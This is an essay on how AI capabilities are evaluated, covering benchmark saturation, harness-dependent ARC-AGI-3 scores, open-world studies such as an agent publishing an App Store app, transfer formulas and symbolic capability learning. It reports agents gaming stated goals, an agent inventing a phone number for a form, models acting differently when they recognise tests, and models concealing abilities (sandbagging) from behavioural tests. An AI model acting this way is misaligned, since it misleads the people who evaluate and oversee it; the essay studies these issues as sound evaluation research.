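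Benchmark makers respond with harder tests. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that Chollet began in 2019, is in its third version, which consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of results up to February 2026, recorded scores of 93.0% on the first version, 68.8% on the second and 13% on a preview of the third. It took the drops between versions as evidence of fundamental limits in how AI systems combine reasoning steps. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, in one of two set-ups. The 13% score, though a fair description of systems in February, was therefore a poor basis for predicting what later systems would be unable to do.

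Indexes that combine many benchmarks need rebuilding too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced or revised much of its index, and 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy". When the rebuilt index launched, the leading model scored 58. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

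Some new tests still leave models plenty of room to improve. The best model scores 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of specialist work in fields such as chip design and finance. But nobody yet knows how a GDPx score relates to performance in practice. Evaluators learn this over years of comparing scores with experience, and they have to start again each time they replace a test.

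Flawed items also distort an assessment more when a system can solve nearly every item. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have faulty answer keys that reject every correct answer. These items account for 12% of the failures of a system that can solve 60% of the benchmark, but 84% of the failures of a system that can solve 99%. An evaluator who studies the stronger system's failures will mostly find mistakes in the benchmark.

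SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, had this problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that fixed every bug properly might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a score above that level could come from recalled solutions. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found flawed items in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind.

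### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same set of games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

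The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. The effect of the harness is still large when the effort is equal:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

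More reasoning appears to help the model a great deal with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the other harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the higher scores to two settings, which retain the model's reasoning and compress long conversations. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

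The change also moved GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The news site The Decoder reports that Sol's new score was 38.3%, while Opus 5 had set the previous record with 30.2%. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and offers them to all its programming customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company's model runs with different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

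So it is unclear what "the capability" of GPT-6 Astra refers to. The harness is one of the "appropriate conditions" in Harding and Sharadin's definition, and which harness is appropriate depends on who is asking. Someone comparing two models has reason to run both in the same harness. A regulator who wants to know what a model could enable should look at the highest score from any available harness. A company that plans to use the model needs a score from its own harness, which probably differs from both of ARC Prize's.

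The harness may well matter more for strong models than for weak ones. For example, a harness that lets a system remember its earlier moves is of little use until the system can work out the first level of a game and apply what it learned to the second.

### Longer tasks and fewer trials

A model can answer an exam question in seconds, but an agent may need days to finish a job. METR (2026) says that most tasks in its original test set took human contractors eight hours or less, so it has to build longer ones as agents improve. To find out how long a task takes a person, evaluators pay people to do it. Having three people attempt each of forty 40-hour tasks takes 4,800 hours of skilled work before any AI system is tested.

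Running the agents also costs money. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that one experiment, in which agents built a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), cost about $20,000. Their own experiment with a phone app cost about $1,000. At those prices, the 300 trials without a failure needed to bring the upper bound on a failure rate down to 1% would cost $6 million for the compiler and $300,000 for the app.

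The results of long tasks are also harder to score. Anthropic's agents produced a compiler that could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Kapoor and colleagues describe how enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics pointed to the gap between this compiler and what a competent engineer would write. Scoring the compiler only on whether it could compile Linux would have hidden this disagreement without resolving it.

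Benchmark makers can avoid such disputes by choosing tasks that a computer can check. But developers favour the same tasks for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for, and some software platforms are used for both. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In the notation used earlier, choosing tasks that a computer can check means that the test distribution P gives most weight to the tasks on which r(μ) is rising fastest.

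Evidence from real work also supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

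Agents' success at the work of OpenAI's staff depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involve launching it, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research task an agent can complete. Company estimates and benchmark scores are only loosely comparable, because they may use different standards of success. The comparison still gives a buyer reason to doubt that a high score in programming carries over to work that needs judgement.

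### Results that go out of date

Successive updates can change the expected scores r(μ) a lot within months. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A manager who planned October's work with March's estimates would have expected half as many successes on the shorter tasks as one who used October's.

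Updates can also make a system worse at something. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants, a problem that had seemed solved. This is one person's summary of mostly negative user feedback. If it is right, a customer who switched to the new model because of its benchmark scores could have lost an ability those scores don't measure.

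Agents change even when the model stays the same. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, cite a practice in which users of Anthropic's coding agent record each failure in instruction files that the agent keeps using. An agent's environment changes too, so an agent with internet access may find a published solution to a task that it would have had to work out a year earlier.

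### The assumption that coverage does not rise

Wang and Huang offer a more general reason why evaluation might fall behind. They describe the quality of an agent's work as a list of N dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity, of which an evaluation scores only K. Coverage in their sense counts aspects of quality, not tasks. They write K_eff for effective coverage, the number of dimensions the evaluation really captures, and B for the agent's capability. They then assume that

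∂K_eff/∂B ≤ 0

which means that effective coverage stays the same or falls as capability rises.

Wang and Huang support the assumption by arguing that a more capable agent produces more complex work, with longer chains of tool use and more intricate reasoning. Judging that work takes more information, but the evaluation still returns the same few numbers. This can happen even if the agent hides nothing. They appeal to the data processing inequality, which Kaur applied to answers from a single test session. They don't claim to have proved the assumption, which they call "plausible but not undeniable".

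The inequality limits how much a score can convey about a piece of work, but it doesn't imply that the score captures fewer dimensions as the work becomes more complex. Lean, for example, can check a long proof for correctness just as completely as a short one. That assumption also leaves out how evaluators may respond, such as by using stronger models as graders. It is most convincing when an evaluator keeps the same test while the systems improve.

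Wang and Huang do prove a related result about tools, given their axioms. An agent with T tools can use each one well or badly, and it can also combine them well or badly. If α is the share of pairs that interact, the number of quality dimensions is at least

N(T) = T + α · T(T − 1)/2

If a fifth of the pairs of tools interact and an evaluator checks each tool separately, the evaluation covers at most 53% of the dimensions for an agent with 10 tools and 17% for one with 50. To keep up, the evaluator has to increase effort with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable in practice. However, their count treats all dimensions alike. If users rely on a handful of combinations, an evaluator can test those and lose little by ignoring the rest.

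### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can also study a few real tasks closely instead of running many trials. Kapoor and colleagues call such studies open-world evaluations and propose them as a complement to benchmarks. Evaluators typically give an agent one task, or very few, that would take a person days or weeks, in a setting with live users or services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study. The evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading logs of what it did. A study can lack one of these features and still count as open-world. The compiler experiment, for example, ran in a closed environment.

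In other examples, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model run a small office shop with real customers and money, and hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with a million lines of code. Across the studies they surveyed, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents kept long programming projects on course with a well-designed harness, but were unreliable at operating software through its on-screen interface. Unsupervised agents often found ways to satisfy the stated goal without doing what the experimenters wanted.

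The group's own project, CRUX, began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the steps around the programming, such as obtaining certificates, posting a privacy policy and completing Apple's forms. They used the model Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. They told the agent it was being evaluated, because capable models increasingly recognise tests anyway and may behave differently when they do.

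The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The researchers counted only the other one against the agent, which had lost track of login details they had given it. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

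A pass mark would have recorded little more than the agent's success. The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. While waiting, it also reorganised its work without being prompted and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the published app even though its sound switch does nothing.

For some purposes, one success is enough evidence. An app store worried about a flood of automated submissions needs to know whether an agent can get through the process at all. The researchers told Apple what they had found four weeks before they published. A benchmark might have counted Apple's security dialogs as failures of the agent, and so provided no warning.

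One success is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it rules out only true success rates below 5%. Small samples also can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections in this run, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

Human intervention makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers treated the crash as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. If they had treated the harness as part of the system, as a customer would have to, they would have counted two failures instead of one. They recommend that evaluators record when, why and how people step in, and publish the logs so that outsiders can check such decisions. But the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and any reader could miss something important.

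Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) says that the project plans a new experiment every one to two months, or at most about twelve a year. The App Store result may help a company predict whether an agent could file its tax return, since both jobs involve official forms and a long wait for a reply. But the company can make that prediction only if it knows which of these shared features decided the App Store result.

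## What an abstraction is and how it could carry results to new tasks

A company that compares a tax return with the App Store task by two shared features ignores everything else about both jobs. An abstraction does this systematically by mapping every concrete task to a description that uses only a few features. The list of features available for writing descriptions is called the vocabulary. Many tasks can have the same description, and the set of all tasks with a given description is called a cell.

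Software engineers use a simple form of abstraction to check programs for errors. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) describes a program's state with a set of yes-or-no statements and maps each state to a string of bits, with a 1 for every true statement. An evaluator could describe the hospital robot's deliveries in the same way, with the statements "the route needs a lift", "the order must stay cold" and "the corridor is crowded". Taking insulin to the third floor at night and taking a vaccine to the fifth floor on a quiet afternoon would both become 110. Three statements divide all possible deliveries into at most eight cells.

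Features can also be categories or levels. A benchmark's list of subjects is an abstraction because it puts each question under one subject and ignores the differences between questions within that subject. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* describes ADeLe, an evaluation method that scores tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is.

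Srivastava and Verma illustrate the loss of detail with a video game. The agent's record of the game is a long list of pixel colours, while the user's description gives only the positions of the player, the monster, the key and the door. Every screen with those four things in the same places gets the same description. If the door's colour showed whether it was locked, the user's description would leave that information out. The loss also affects what counts as success. "The medicine is in room 12" is true whether the box is on the shelf or on the floor, so a robot can meet that goal by leaving the box on the floor, which a nurse would not accept.

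### Abstraction as a tool and as a tested ability

Researchers also use "abstraction" for something an AI system does. The ARC puzzles test this ability. As Vahdati and colleagues explain, a typical puzzle in the first two versions shows three to five pairs of coloured grids that all follow one hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. The solver must find the abstraction for itself, whereas in abstraction-based assessment the evaluator chooses it and the system doesn't need to know about it.

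An evaluator's abstract description of a system and the system's own ability to abstract don't depend on each other. An evaluator can describe a lift controller almost completely with a few statements about floors and doors, although the controller cannot abstract anything. If a model solves every ARC puzzle, that is one more test result, and the evaluator still has to justify applying it to tasks involving contracts or deliveries.

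Evaluators can also apply an abstraction to the puzzles themselves, by sorting them by a describable feature and reporting success for each group. Vahdati and colleagues group the tasks in the first version of ARC by what they require. They report that more than 90% of systems solved simple uniform transformations, while success was 40–60% on tasks about objects and geometry and below 10% on tasks with several steps of reasoning. Newer models have exceeded these figures.

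A system that groups tasks as the evaluator does would probably behave more consistently within each group, and so be easier to assess. A high score on puzzles is only weak evidence that a system groups tasks this way, because it may reach the right answers without using the intended abstraction. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) investigates this possibility.

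### Possible and confirmed behaviour

A description that omits details can be wrong in two directions. Suppose the vocabulary records only the hospital robot's location. When the robot starts from the pharmacy, it reaches the lift with enough charge to continue to the ward, but when it starts from the basement store, it arrives with its battery nearly empty and has to stop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues distinguish "may" steps from "must" steps. A step from one cell to another is a may step if the system can take it from at least one concrete situation in the first cell, and a must step if the system can take it from every situation in that cell.

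A description made of may steps contains the steps store to lift, pharmacy to lift, and lift to ward. Joining the first and last gives a journey from the store to the ward, which the robot cannot complete. This description is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every possible behaviour and usually some impossible behaviour. A description made of must steps omits lift to ward, because the robot cannot make that move with an empty battery. It therefore omits the journey from the pharmacy to the ward, which the robot completes every time. This description is an under-approximation, meaning that it includes only confirmed behaviour and usually omits some real behaviour. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* defines an over-approximation as a set that contains the true set, and an under-approximation as a set contained in the true set.

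The choice of description depends on the claim. To show that the robot never takes medicine to the wrong room, a regulator needs an over-approximation. If that description contains no route to the wrong room, the robot has none, though the regulator may have to investigate some false alarms. A nurse who wants to rely on the robot needs an under-approximation. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) sets a standard of this kind by defining a described capability as "realizable" if the agent can reach the stated outcome whenever the stated conditions are true.

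Adding the statement "the battery is more than half full" would remove both errors in the robot example. Păsăreanu and colleagues automate this kind of repair for software. Their method runs the real program but stores only the description of each state it reaches, so every error it finds is real. A theorem prover checks each step for lost detail. If it cannot rule out a loss, the method adds statements and starts again, and for some programs this process never ends. In their small example, the statement "x is less than 2" covers both x = 0 and x = 1. After reaching one of these states, the search treats the other as already visited and misses what follows from it. Adding "x is less than 1" separates them and makes the description exact.

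An evaluator with only black-box access has no program text to give a theorem prover. One successful delivery confirms only a may step. To confirm a must step, the evaluator would have to try every situation in the cell or know that they are all alike. Tests cannot supply an over-approximation either, since the system might be able to do things that nobody has seen it do. Evaluators therefore often settle for a success rate in each cell.

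### The transfer formula

With a success rate for each cell, an evaluator can try to predict performance on a different mix of tasks. As before, P is the test distribution and Q the distribution of use. Write Q(c) for the share of use that belongs to cell c, and r_Q(c) for the system's average score on the instances that users bring from that cell. Grouping the terms of S(Q) by cell gives

S(Q) = Σ Q(c) · r_Q(c)

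where the sum now runs over cells. This is always true, but the evaluator doesn't know r_Q(c), because nobody has scored those instances. What the evaluator has is r_P(c), the average score on the test instances in the same cell. Substituting one for the other gives the transfer formula:

S(Q) = Σ Q(c) · r_P(c)

The formula is correct if the success rate within each cell is the same in tests and in use, and the tests sampled every cell that occurs in use. Provided the system itself stays the same, the first condition holds if the system does equally well on everything in a cell, or if the instances within the cell occur in the same proportions in both settings. An update, a different harness, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can break this condition even if the tasks don't change.

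Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. An office whose work is 80% easy and 20% hard can expect it to succeed on 84% of tasks (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84). With the opposite mix, the expected success rate is 51%.

Suppose that half of the hard test tasks came in a familiar format, where the assistant succeeded 70% of the time, and half in an unfamiliar one, where it succeeded 10% of the time. The average is still 40%. If all the second office's hard tasks are in unfamiliar formats, its expected success is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27, about half of what the formula predicted. If they are all in familiar formats, it is 75%. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this problem, because they would only have estimated the 40% more precisely. An evaluator who knows only that the tasks are "hard" can therefore place the office's expected success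 anywhere between 27% and 75%, and can narrow that range only by splitting the cell or learning which formats the office uses.

Statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call post-stratification. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that it needs only summary data from each group, which helps a buyer who cannot see individual test results. When some groups contain few observations, statisticians can use a model that also draws on data from the other groups. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) gives the same formula for applying a medical finding from one population to another. In that setting, the groups must be defined by enough variables that, within each group, the outcome does not depend on which population a person belongs to.

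Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define "transportability" as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population. They draw diagrams that mark where the two populations may differ, and give procedures for using a diagram to decide, before anyone collects data, whether the transfer is possible. Justifying the transfer therefore requires knowledge of what affects the outcome, which a larger experiment cannot replace.

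Importance weighting of single instances cannot handle instances that never occur in the tests, and most contracts and conversations never do. Cells can help because two collections of contracts can fill the same cells without having a contract in common. *Mandoline* (2021) uses this fact to estimate a model's performance on new data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. The user defines groups of inputs, called slices, and the method reweights the old results to match how often each slice occurs in the new data. The estimate can be accurate even when the two datasets share no inputs, but its bias depends on how well the slices capture the difference between them.

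Researchers have begun to apply the formula to language models. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines "deployment-weighted" scores, assuming that outcomes for a given task profile stay the same and only the mix of profiles changes. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new programming benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. A neural network learns how common each sort of prompt is in each benchmark, so nobody has to define cells by hand. But a user can't read the network's internal description to notice that it omits something important.

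The weights matter more when success varies more between cells. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweights the scores of 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The best model scores 0.7969 if every subject counts equally, 0.7955 if every question does, and 0.7762 if science and engineering subjects count for more. The ranking of the models does not change. By contrast, Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones. If a model scored 90% on the easier tests and 15% on the harder ones, reducing the share of easier tests from 80% to 20% would lower its average from 75% to 30%.

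Equal weights can also systematically overstate how reliable a system is for its users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a benchmark that counts each region of the task space once, regardless of size. In the model, the system is less reliable in large regions, and users land in those more often than in small ones. In the baseline case, where region sizes vary like the gaps between random events, the average error variance for users is twice what the benchmark implies.

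### Four premises

The case for carrying results to new tasks in this way has four premises:

1. New tasks share describable features with tested ones.
2. Those features decide whether the system succeeds.
3. An evaluator can read the features off a task before anyone runs it.
4. The tests cover the cells that matter.

If they are all true, the transfer formula gives the expected success rate for a new mix of tasks. It can also help with a single task. The nurse with an urgent order can look up the robot's success rate for cold deliveries by lift through an empty corridor, instead of relying on its average over all deliveries. This is still only a rate, so her delivery may fail.

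A task whose important features can't be expressed in the vocabulary would falsify the claim that new tasks share describable features with tested ones. Such cases are easy to overlook because the mapping gives every task a description. Suppose someone asks the robot to calm a frightened patient in a quiet room on the same floor. The three statements about lifts, cold storage and crowds are all false, so the request gets the description 000, the same description as delivering a towel to that room. An evaluator who looked only at the description would predict success based on the towel deliveries.

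The claim that the features decide success is false if tasks with the same description have reliably different success rates, like the hard tasks in familiar and unfamiliar formats. A few mixed results don't show this, since a system that succeeds 40% of the time on every task will also produce both successes and failures. The evaluator has to repeat individual tasks. If a system attempts each of ten hard tasks twenty times and its success rate is 40% on every task, most tasks will have about eight successes. In the invented example, half would have about fourteen and half about two.

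Even a clean result here covers only the tested tasks, because the cell may contain others that differ in a way the tests never varied. If every hard test task had come in a familiar format, repeated runs would have given about fourteen successes each time, and the evaluator would have had no reason to suspect that format mattered.

Some features predict success well but are unavailable when the user needs them. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrites test questions in different writing styles, sorts the questions into ten difficulty groups by the average score of all the models tested. The researchers used the groups to avoid ending up with too many easy questions, because hard ones more often failed to yield a usable rewrite. The method works for that purpose because the models had already answered every question, but a user with a new task has no such scores and cannot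 tell which group the task belongs to.

An evaluator can check whether people can read the features in advance by asking several of them to describe the same tasks without seeing any results. If their descriptions disagree, or if they change a task from "easy" to "hard" after watching the system fail, then people can't read that vocabulary's features in advance. The user also has to describe a sample of their upcoming work, because the formula requires Q(c).

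Coverage is the easiest premise to check, at least for the cells the vocabulary defines. An evaluator can list the cells that users' tasks fall into and count the tests in each. The premise is false if any cell with substantial use has no tests, and nearly false if one has only three or four.

The premises are hard to satisfy together, because adding features makes it more plausible that success is uniform within a cell but also multiplies the cells. Ten yes-or-no statements can produce 1,024 cells, and running 300 trials in each would take 307,200 trials. With no features, there is a single cell, and the formula reduces to the benchmark average. If there are enough features to separate every instance, success is uniform within each cell because the cell holds only one instance, but no untested task falls in a tested cell. An abstraction is useful only between these extremes, if a few features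 account for most of the variation in success.

A sufficiently good abstraction would provide the link between model and tasks that Wu and colleagues consider necessary for certifying rule-like abilities. If a deterministic system either succeeds on every task in a cell or fails on all of them, one test per cell establishes how it does on every task. An adding program that fails on one hidden run of inputs violates this condition, unless the vocabulary happens to pick out that run.

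### What an evaluator can distinguish

A prediction computed from a description is the same for every task in the cell. An evaluator who records only whether a task is easy or hard has to predict 40% for both formats of hard task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) builds a general theory on this point. Its cells are sets of inputs that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent may be the system under test, a human grader or a language model acting as judge. The theory assumes that an input affects an agent's behaviour only through what the agent perceives of it, so a judge must give the same verdict on any two inputs it cannot tell apart.

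Mahran's example is a judge that grades solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution. In Mahran's "echo test", the judge sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the solution it sent.

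A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass this test, but so can one that reads only the answer, and their replies may be identical. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in that digit, so if the judge's verdicts on them differ, it fails on at least one. A model that is trying to pass and fails therefore misses a distinction that the judge draws. A pass on all twenty solutions shows that the model draws every distinction the judge draws, but not whether it draws more.

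The asymmetry arises because an agent can ignore a difference it perceives but cannot respond to one it doesn't. Mahran proves that, if the judge tries every input, no other test it can grade would establish more than the echo test about which distinctions a model draws. A judge that perceives more can raise this limit, but harder questions or a better harness for the model cannot. An evaluator cannot tell from the results that the judge is too coarse, because the model passes either way.

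A second judge helps only if it can separate inputs that the first cannot, so ten copies of the judge that reads final answers are no better than one. Adding a judge that reads only the reasoning makes it possible to distinguish all twenty solutions. The two judges together can then establish that a cooperative model reads the reasoning, which the first judge alone could not.

Even this pair of judges cannot show that a model lacks the ability. A model that reads the reasoning but hides that it does can reply exactly as a model that doesn't read it would, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. Mahran concludes that a safety case has to assume the model's cooperation if it infers from behaviour alone that the model lacks an ability. Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would make matters worse, because if the judge tries every input, this rule flags every honest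 model that misses one of the judge's distinctions and never flags a model that conceals by matching the judge exactly.

Changing a model's weights can reveal abilities that tests of its behaviour miss. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of language models that had been told to underperform. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. According to Mahran, a small part of the model carries out the concealment, and noise disrupts that part before it disrupts the ability. An outside evaluator with only black-box access cannot run this experiment.

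The theory is about distinguishing inputs, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. A program that copies its input passes the echo test and can do nothing else. The proofs also assume that perception is all or nothing, and Mahran leaves graded perception as an open problem. Random answers are easier to handle. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs that the judge can, and answers at random, it passes on both at most a quarter of the time, and on m repetitions of both with a probability of at most 4^(−m). Testing every input is infeasible, and the theory gives no estimate of how many tests are needed to find a pair that a model confuses. It also shows only that concealment is possible, not that any particular system can or will do it.

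For a buyer with no reason to suspect concealment, the limit on the judge matters more than the limit on detecting hidden abilities. A judge that cannot tell sound reasoning from a lucky answer will count both as successes in every cell, however carefully the evaluator has drawn the cells. A coarse vocabulary is easier to fix than a coarse judge, because an evaluator who has kept the individual tasks and scores can add "familiar format" to the vocabulary later and recalculate the old results without running new tests. With only the averages for easy and hard tasks, the evaluator would have to start again.

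## Symbolic models of an agent's capabilities, learned by querying it

A capability model describes what an agent can do, when it can do it, and with what outcomes. If the outcome of one capability meets the conditions for another, a user can chain the two and predict the result of a task that nobody has tested as a whole. For example, the nurse might want the robot to collect two boxes from different floors and recharge on the way. If nobody has tested such a task, a success rate for each cell doesn't help her predict the result.

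Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, have published a series of algorithms that learn symbolic models of black-box agents' capabilities. The algorithms choose each test so that its result will rule out some of the remaining candidate models, rather than scoring the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

### Predicates, preconditions and effects

The models use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) or close variants of it. PDDL is a notation from automated planning research that dates from 1998. Its predicates are statements with blanks, such as "?box is in ?room", where a question mark introduces each blank. Filling the blanks with particular objects gives a statement that is true or false in any given state.

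PDDL describes an action by its precondition, which lists what must be true or false before the agent can carry it out, and its effect, which lists what becomes true or false afterwards. In simplified notation, the hospital robot's action for picking up a box might be:

```
pick-up (?box, ?room)
  precondition: robot-in(?room), box-in(?box, ?room), hand-empty
  effect:       holding(?box), not box-in(?box, ?room), not hand-empty
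```

Everything that the effect doesn't mention stays as it was.

In a hospital with 200 boxes and 40 rooms, this description covers 8,000 combinations of box and room. An evaluator who has tested a few of them can predict the rest, unless the boxes or rooms differ in some important way that the predicates leave out, such as a box's weight. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then use the descriptions to work out whether the robot can reach a goal that nobody has tried.

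### Keystrokes and capabilities

An accurate description of an agent's actions can still be of little use. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* illustrates this with a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon, get a key and escape through a door. The agent's actions are five keystrokes. A user can't tell from the available keystrokes whether the agent can defeat Ganon, because they are the same for an expert player and a poor one.

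The paper therefore uses "action" for the choices open to any agent in the game, and "capability" for what a particular agent can bring about through its own planning or learning. An update can change an agent's capabilities without changing the keystrokes available to it.

The researchers' algorithm learned a capability it labelled "c4". It applies when the monster is alive and the player is in a neighbouring cell. Afterwards the monster is defeated, its cell is empty, and the player is no longer next to it. A person reading this description recognises the capability as "defeat Ganon".

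### The agent interrogation algorithm

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) introduces the first algorithm in the series, the agent interrogation algorithm, which learns descriptions of actions. It needs a vocabulary from the user, a list of action names from the agent, and a simulator in which the agent can act. The user also defines each predicate in a form that a computer can check against any state of the simulator.

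Suppose a simplified hospital robot has three actions: pick up the box, travel to the ward, and put down the box. The vocabulary has four predicates: the robot is at the pharmacy, the box is at the pharmacy, the robot is holding the box, and the battery is charged. Each predicate may appear in each action's precondition and effect, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 places to fill.

Each place has three possible values. In a precondition, the predicate may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. In an effect, it may become true, become false, or stay as it was. There are 3^24 (about 2.8 × 10^11) ways to fill the 24 places. Some of these are redundant, since an action that requires a charged battery does not need an effect that charges it. Excluding such cases leaves seven options for each of the 12 pairs of action and predicate, which gives 7^12 (about 1.4 × 10^10) models.

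An evaluator can't just ask the agent what belongs in each place, because many agents have no record of their own preconditions and effects. Instead the algorithm works through the places one at a time. For the battery in the precondition of "travel", it proceeds as follows:

1. It makes three candidate models, which share everything learned so far. In one, travelling requires a charged battery. In another it requires a flat one, and in the last the battery doesn't matter.
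2. It picks two of the candidates and uses a planner to find a query, which consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions for which the two predict different results.
3. The agent carries out the sequence in the simulator. Its answer is the number of steps it completed and the state in which it ended.
4. The algorithm discards any candidate that the answer contradicts, then goes on to another pair or another place.

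Suppose the robot starts at the pharmacy with a charged battery and the query is "travel". The candidate that requires a flat battery predicts that the robot will stay where it is. The robot reaches the ward, so the algorithm discards that candidate. To distinguish between the other two, the algorithm starts the robot with a flat battery. If the robot still travels, the battery doesn't matter.

If the robot stays put, it may have failed for a reason the algorithm hasn't learned yet. The algorithm therefore searches its stored states for one in which the robot can travel, then changes one predicate at a time to find which ones the action depends on. Here the robot travels when the battery is charged and stays put when only the charge is missing, so travelling requires a charged battery.

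The algorithm never has to list the billions of complete models. Each candidate leaves the unexamined places blank, so it represents every complete model that matches it in the places already filled. Discarding one of the three candidates at the first place eliminates about 9.4 × 10^10 complete models, a third of the ways to fill the 24 places. Settling each further place divides the number of remaining models by three. If every place ends with a single value, the algorithm considers only 72 candidates.

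Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem they construct has a solution if some sequence of actions from a given starting state distinguishes the two candidate models. They also prove that the algorithm always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own, meaning that no query of this type could distinguish them. Both results assume that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's true model and that each precondition is a list of requirements that must all hold.

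The researchers tested the algorithm on ten agents built from the models used in international planning competitions. These are some of the results:

| Planning domain | Places to fill | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (moving balls between rooms) | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 1,476 | 370 |
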